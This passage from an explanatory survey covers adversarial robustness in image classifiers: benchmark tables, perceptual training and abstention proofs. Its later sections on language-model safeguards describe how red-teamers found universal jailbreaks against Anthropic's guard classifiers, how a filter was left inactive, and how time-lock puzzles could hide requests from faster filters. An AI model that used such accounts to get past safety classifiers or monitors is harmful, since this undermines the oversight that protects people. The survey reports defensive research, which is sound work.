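| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small ℓ∞ changes also helped against the other attacks when the limit was 4/255 or less. Above 8/255, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks kept rising for a while, but robustness to the others fell. A developer who tested only against ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen a limit of 16/255 and got a network that was worse against the other attacks.

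Training against ℓ2 attacks worked better, with a best average of 50.7, and improved the scores for every attack except fog. Training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together took twice as much computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Networks trained directly against one of the attacks scored above 80 on it, far higher than these averages.

In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack has its own settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and PGD searches for the most damaging values within a limit. The limit applies to the settings, so the pixels may change far more than in an ordinary small-perturbation attack. The attacker knows the network's parameters, but the defender may not train on the attacks used in the test.

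The main test averages accuracy over eight attacks. To check that the pictures kept their labels, four people looked at each one, and the majority named the right class about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for unaltered pictures. The networks did far worse:

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training |
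|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 76.8% | 87.3% |
| ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| Wood-grain rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 34.4% |
| Colours shifted in bands | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 16.1% |
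| Coarse pixels | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 27.1% | 4.0% |
| Striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 19.5% | 23.1% |
| Average of the last eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 25.8% | 19.2% |

The three ResNet-50 columns give the fairest comparison because only the training differs. Small-perturbation training helped against most of the attacks, but hardly at all against coloured polygons and striped noise. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training because it performs better on average. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 training and 10.4% for ℓ∞ training.

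ConvNeXt-V2-large is a bigger and newer network with no adversarial training. It failed on every picture under the small-perturbation attack, yet its average against the eight attacks was higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Robustness to small changes is therefore a poor guide to robustness against other attacks when networks differ in size and design. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the two kinds of robustness are correlated among adversarially trained networks, but don't give a coefficient. Across the ten networks in their main table, with and without adversarial training, the coefficient works out at about 0.44. Those networks include many of the best performers, so the figure may not hold more widely. OODRobustBench found that the relationship depended heavily on the attack.

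DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, had the highest average, 27.7%, but that figure may be too high. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, DINOv2's accuracy was 15.3% against PGD but 0.0% against two stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The same two attacks lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight other attacks also rely on PGD, so they may have missed many of DINOv2's errors too.

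### Where the training does help

Small-perturbation training is most useful when the attacker searches for damaging settings. After such a search, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the ordinary ResNet-50 had 1.6% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained one 13.9%. When they ran the attacks with random settings instead, the ℓ2-trained network did worse than the ordinary one, with 43.2% accuracy compared with 55.2%. Much of that gap reflects its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, since both networks kept roughly three-quarters of their original accuracy.

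On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a method that blends training pictures with other images, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised average accuracy against the eight attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%. It also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures. A method that learns which perturbations to train on, to resist several norms at once, reached 51.1% against the eight attacks, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training at 8/255. Multi-norm training can therefore help against attacks outside those norms, although simply combining ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training on ImageNet pictures added almost nothing.

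Developers increasingly start from a network already trained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined how much the choice of starting network matters by comparing 40 pre-trained networks, two training losses and three ways of adapting the network, across six datasets. Every network was trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then tested on unaltered pictures, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and 11 common corruptions such as blur and snow.

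Convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the growing popularity of transformers. Updating all the parameters worked better than updating only the last layer. When computing power was limited, the best starting point was a network that had already had adversarial training, but this advantage shrank in larger networks. The better of the two losses was TRADES, which trains on the unaltered picture x and adds a penalty if the attacked version x′ changes the network's output:

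L(f(x), y) + β · D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

These findings apply to networks of 5 to 90 million parameters with little training data for the final task. They also provide little evidence about attacks like those of Kaufmann and colleagues, because the only unfamiliar attacks in the tests used other norms and nobody searched for the snow or blur that would cause the most errors.

### Is this a security problem?

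Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that defences against small perturbations do not address a realistic threat. They examined the examples that defence papers gave as motivation and found an easier attack in nearly every case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the number plate so that it overexposes the photograph. Neither attack requires a subtle change or any knowledge of machine learning.

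They also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier with changes that leave the digit readable. An attack that altered only the background, at least a few pixels away from the strokes, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the classifier. Digits generated by Song and colleagues later also fooled certified classifiers.

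An attacker may succeed without altering any pictures, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it increases ordinary errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with about 0.5% for the best ordinary network. Gilmer and colleagues therefore urged researchers to present these defences as contributions to machine learning, where removing any error is worthwhile, and to base claims about security on real attacks.

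Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, dissented in part. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect attacks. If a share q of inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · (accuracy on ordinary inputs) + q · (accuracy under attack)

By this formula, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 does better than the ordinary one if more than 37% of inputs are small-perturbation attacks. For Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks, the share must exceed 62%. The best CIFAR-10 model needs only about 7%, assuming that an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, but this figure also covers only small-perturbation attacks. Few systems receive such a high share of attacks, though a developer might accept lower overall accuracy if one successful attack does much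 more harm than an ordinary mistake.

This supports Gilmer and colleagues' main point, since the benefit depends heavily on attackers following rules they have little reason to follow. They also wrote that without certainty about the attacker, greater robustness "has no clear relationship to security", but the later tests suggest a weak relationship. Small-perturbation training with ℓ2 limits raised ResNet-50's accuracy by at least seven percentage points against six of the eight unfamiliar attacks.

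The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, as Croce and colleagues put it. This is true by definition if the attacker can make any change that keeps the label, because that includes small changes. ConvNeXt-V2-large may do fairly well against warping and wood-grain rings, but an attacker who can edit its input digitally would use a small perturbation and succeed every time. The reply is weaker when the attacker can't control individual pixels. Someone who re-films a boxing match from a television screen can't deliver a precise change of 4/255, so a copyright detector could catch the copy without being robust to such changes.

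Croce and colleagues also point to uses outside security. Adversarially trained networks can be better starting points for new tasks and easier to interpret, and the same training can stabilise GANs. These are the kind of reasons Gilmer and colleagues asked for.

Another argument for studying small perturbations is that they are one of the few problems defined precisely enough for progress to be visible, whereas attacks on language models have no agreed limit. The rise from 66.56% to 75.28% on RobustBench is good evidence for this. Even so, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. RobustBench reduced such overestimates by using a standard set of strong attacks and excluding kinds of defence that those attacks can't test reliably, such as classifiers that give random answers.

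Defences can now also be tested precisely on inputs other than small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested testing them on families of label-preserving changes not used in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues built a test of this kind with fixed limits and a single score. This test still lacks an equivalent of AutoAttack, so a high score may mean that PGD failed to find the errors, as it did for DINOv2.

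## What can a defence promise against inputs of any kind?

A certified defence can promise correct answers because the ε-ball around a picture has an exact boundary. Nobody can define such a boundary around all the pictures that people would recognise as a frog. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out a more basic obstacle in *Beyond Perturbations*. A classifier that must always answer can't promise any accuracy, because an attacker can keep submitting one input that it gets wrong.

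Defenders have tried three strategies, and each offers a different kind of promise:

| Strategy | What it can promise | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a wider set of attacks | measured accuracy against the attacks tried so far | accuracy on ordinary inputs, computing time |
| Decline to answer doubtful inputs | a proven limit on errors, under strong assumptions | unanswered inputs, and a wait for enough of them to compare |
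| Put a separate guard around the model | a measured amount of effort needed to break it | refusals of harmless requests, computing time |

### Bounding distance as people see it

Training for several norms at once usually makes a model less robust to each than training for that norm alone, and it leaves out attacks that no norm describes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm with an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. They wanted one limit to cover every change that people would fail to notice, whether it affects pixel values, colours or shapes.

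The estimate, called LPIPS, comes from a neural network's activations, the values that its units take at each layer. At every position in a layer, the method rescales the activations to a combined length of 1, so activations of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. It then corrects for the size of each layer and joins all the values into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their vectors:

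d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training keeps Mądry and colleagues' minimum over a maximum, with this distance in place of the norm:

min over θ of E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner search is harder than PGD, because clipping pixel values no longer brings a picture back inside the limit. One of the team's attacks instead maximises the loss minus a penalty, which starts once the picture has moved further than ε:

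L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The full attack tries several values of λ. A faster version for training skips this step and sometimes overshoots the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the distance matches human perception by showing people an original and an attacked picture for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers across seven kinds of attack. When the distance was computed from AlexNet's activations, its average for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs in which people noticed a difference.

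They then trained networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and tested them with five attacks: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, JPEG artefacts, warping and recolouring. In the third column, a picture counts only if the network withstood all five:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | All five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
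| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, distances from the network itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, distances from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Neither perceptual network was trained on any of the five attacks, yet both withstood them at least twice as often as the ℓ2-trained network. The perceptual network that used AlexNet was also slightly more accurate than the ℓ2-trained network on unaltered pictures. Specialised training still gave better protection against the attack it was meant for, with 55.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for the ℓ∞-trained network and 46.8% for the better perceptual one.

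The team's explanation is that pixel norms give very different sizes to changes that people find equally noticeable. LPIPS gives the five attacks similar sizes, so one moderate limit can cover them all.

The five attacks therefore differed from the training attack more in method than in the kind of change they made. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the pictures vulnerable to ℓ2 changes or warping were also vulnerable to their own perceptual attack, so training had already searched much of the same region. When they searched that region harder, with the full attack, accuracy fell to 2.4%. Perceptual training provides no certificate, and it can promise protection only against searches about as strong as those in the tests. It also still starts from an existing picture and gives the altered version the same label. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out visible changes, such as a patch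 stuck on an object, and all pictures made from scratch.

### Thirty rounds of retraining

A defender can also add generated pictures to the training data. Dunn and colleagues tested this on MNIST with Mądry and colleagues' network design. In each round, they fine-tuned a GAN against the current classifier for 5,000 steps and used it to generate 80,000 adversarial digits. They added these to the digits from earlier rounds and trained the classifier until it was almost 100% accurate on the whole collection. They then reset the GAN to its state before any fine-tuning for the next round.

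In each of the first few rounds, the share of the GAN's digits that fooled the classifier rose above 80%. It still did about 30 rounds in, when the collection would have held some 2.4 million digits. But the same kind of classifier soon learned to resist Song and colleagues' attack, which searches the codes of a GAN that never changes.

One such experiment is enough to refute the idea that retraining on generated attacks always works, but it used one small dataset and one network design, so it can't show that retraining never works. Dunn and colleagues conjectured that an unrestricted generator was unlikely to run out of new attacks, though they allowed that someone might find a defence.

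The labels are also in doubt, because people did not check the digits from these rounds. In the same paper's test on a certified classifier, people rejected the intended label for 20% of the digits that had fooled it. If the rate was similar here, the classifier was trained on many false labels, and some of its later apparent errors may have been correct readings of badly drawn digits. The evidence from Go does not have this problem, because the rules determine who wins. There too, a new attacker beat a program that had gone through nine rounds of retraining.

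### A contest without limits on the attack

A classifier that can abstain doesn't have to label every picture correctly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a contest where each defence must label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers receive the defence's code and parameters, and the defence fails if it makes a single confident mistake.

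*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which the attacker may use a picture from any source, such as a photograph, a 3D rendering, an edited composite or the output of a generative model. At least three people then judge the picture, which counts only if all of them are sure that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also look real, be complete and unobstructed, and be at least half the size of the picture. A crayon drawing of a bird would therefore be invalid even though people would recognise it, so even this contest covers only some unrestricted adversarial examples.

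The rules require a defence to answer at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, with no mistakes, so that it can't win by always abstaining. It may abstain on the rest and on every attack. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two using small pixel changes and one that tried many rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues showed that passing the first two would mean little. They stopped both with a few lines of code that add random noise to the picture and report every answer with complete certainty. This hides the information that the attacks rely on without correcting the classifier's errors.

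In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on clean pictures and on all three warm-up attacks, though it was allowed to leave a fifth of the pictures unanswered. An ordinary ImageNet network had scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two pixel attacks. The organisers said they were verifying the entry and preparing to open the contest. The open phase appears never to have started, so although the entry made progress against three known attacks, no defence has faced the unrestricted attackers the contest was designed for.

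### A limit on errors for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that abstention can limit errors whatever inputs the attacker submits. In their setting, every input has a true label of 0 or 1, and the learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a source P. The attacker takes n fresh examples from P and replaces any number of them with arbitrary inputs. The attacker may know everything, including the training data, h and the algorithm. The learner then looks at the n test inputs without their labels and decides which to answer.

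The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true rule belongs to a known class C of possible rules.
- The rule stays the same between training and testing.
- The learner can find the rule in C that makes the fewest errors on any given set of examples.

The size of the guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that rules in C can label in every possible combination. For example, C might consist of the rules that assign 1 to points inside one interval of the number line and 0 to all other points. These rules can label two points in all four ways. They can't label three points in all eight ways, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d is 2.

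The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that is right on every training example.
2. Look for another rule in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet declined.
3. If such a rule exists, decline every input on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

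Each round declines more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Errors are rare because the true rule agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it answers, the true rule would therefore qualify in step 2, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm is also unlikely to decline many genuine test inputs, because it never declines a training example and the genuine inputs come from the same source.

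Theorem 5.3 turns this argument into numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every test set the attacker could choose, the classifier errs on at most a share ε* of it. The algorithm also declines at most a share ε* of the n fresh examples as they were before the attacker replaced any:

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, ε* is about 7.6% with δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000 examples, and about 0.9% with a million examples. Theorem 5.2, a related result, covers future inputs from any fixed source, with somewhat larger constants.

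The theorem sets no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the algorithm can decline. If the attacker replaces the whole test set, it may decline every input. An attacker who only wants to stop the service from answering may therefore succeed, although one who wants a wrong answer mostly fails.

### Why the learner has to see the test inputs

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule gives label 1 to inputs in some unknown interval and 0 to all others. All 1,000 training examples have label 0. The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples or outside their range, but the training data don't show where. The natural classifier outputs 0 for every input.

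An attacker who knows the interval can choose every input from inside it, and the classifier will get them all wrong. If the learner has to choose its refusals in advance, it can be sure of avoiding this only by refusing inputs in every gap, which are nearly all new inputs.

Now suppose the learner sees all 1,000 test inputs before it labels any, and 300 of them lie between 0.412 and 0.413, where there are no training examples. The learner can't tell whether their label is 0 or 1, but it can see that a mistake there could affect all 300, so it declines to answer in that gap. If every gap it still answers contains at most ten test inputs, it makes at most ten errors, because the true interval fits inside one gap. An attacker can therefore cause only a few errors, since placing many inputs in the same gap makes the learner decline them.

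Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, found one example of each that it misread, and made 3,000 copies of each example, changing one pixel slightly in each copy. They mixed the copies with an equal number of genuine letters. The simplified version trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then declines to classify any input that clearly belongs to the test set. It mostly declined the copies and classified the genuine letters accurately. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that judges each input separately, misread the copies.

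SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.81% when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters. Comparing inputs with one another therefore matters most when someone deliberately repeats a mistake. The experiment was also an easy test of the new method, because thousands of near-identical letters stand out and the attacker did not adapt to the second classifier.

The theorem is far from practical for large neural networks. With a VC dimension of one million, modest for such networks, ε* drops below 100% only after more than 50 million labelled examples. Some of this need for data is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do better than a limit proportional to √(d/n), whereas learning without an attacker achieves roughly d/n. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many when there is no attacker.

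The guarantee also depends on C containing the true rule. If the best rule in C is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below about 3.5%. A self-driving car cannot wait for a batch of inputs, though a website could review a day's uploads together and remove pictures afterwards. Refusals may also be more common for groups of people whom the training data represent poorly.

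### A guard trained on synthetic data

Developers of language models use a less formal version of abstention. They leave the model unchanged and add classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The developers start with a constitution, a list in plain language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model writes prompts and replies for every item on the list. The developers then translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add new model-generated attacks. They train one classifier on this material to judge prompts and another to judge replies. The second updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a reply before it is finished.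 When a new threat appears, the developers can change the list and generate new training data.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a domain. They were offered up to $15,000. No jailbreak they reported drew answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype defence also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any commercial product.

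Universal jailbreaks matter most because a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Real attackers can retry, so Sharma and colleagues present a similar calculation as an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

An improved version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked more than 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, describes a week-long public test of a guarded model, on which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers'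 task was easier than it would normally be, because they could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough and the developers did not update the classifiers during the week.

### Cheaper guards, and how to read their scores

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), evaluates prompts and replies together, because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. It also uses much less compute because it checks in two stages. In the final system, a linear probe screens every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

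The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that draws answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
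| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and well measured. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing the model already needs.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. At the simpler two-stage system's rate, the average would be 1.7, so finding one is no evidence of improvement. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

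A defence can have a universal jailbreak even when testers find none. No participant in the paid programme found one for the simpler two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers of the final system spent about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This result measures what those people could do in that time, and better attackers may need less time to find one.

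Better attack systems are also becoming easier to build. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its February goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It used an automated system, tested against the classifiers for biological weapons. Defenders can use such a system to fix weaknesses early, but a well-funded attacker might build one too.

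A safeguard protects only the traffic that passes through it, and a defence can fail without its classifier making a mistake, as happened in two cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors. In the other case, during the first red-teaming programme, a software fault let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged a reply.

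### What a faster filter cannot detect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect and can't see inside it. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can solve a puzzle in the prompt and act on the request hidden inside, but a much faster filter can't distinguish that prompt from an innocent one, if the usual cryptographic assumptions about such puzzles hold.

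The theorem shows that such models exist, but the one in the proof is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way. A second theorem, on filtering replies, shows that for every model there is another model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can separate harmful replies from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. That definition of harm is also contrived, and developers can usually recognise the weapons instructions they want to block.

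Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have no access to the model's internals. The first theorem doesn't rule out the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system, because that probe reads the guarded model's activations. This doesn't prove that the probe would detect a hidden request.

Another option is to let the model judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation's safety. The judge is then as capable as the model, and the assessment adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also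 revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, an attack that misleads the model while it replies might also mislead its assessment.

Because the assessment comes after the reply, it helps detect misuse but can't prevent the first harmful answer. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. The assessments therefore include a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the most serious cases.
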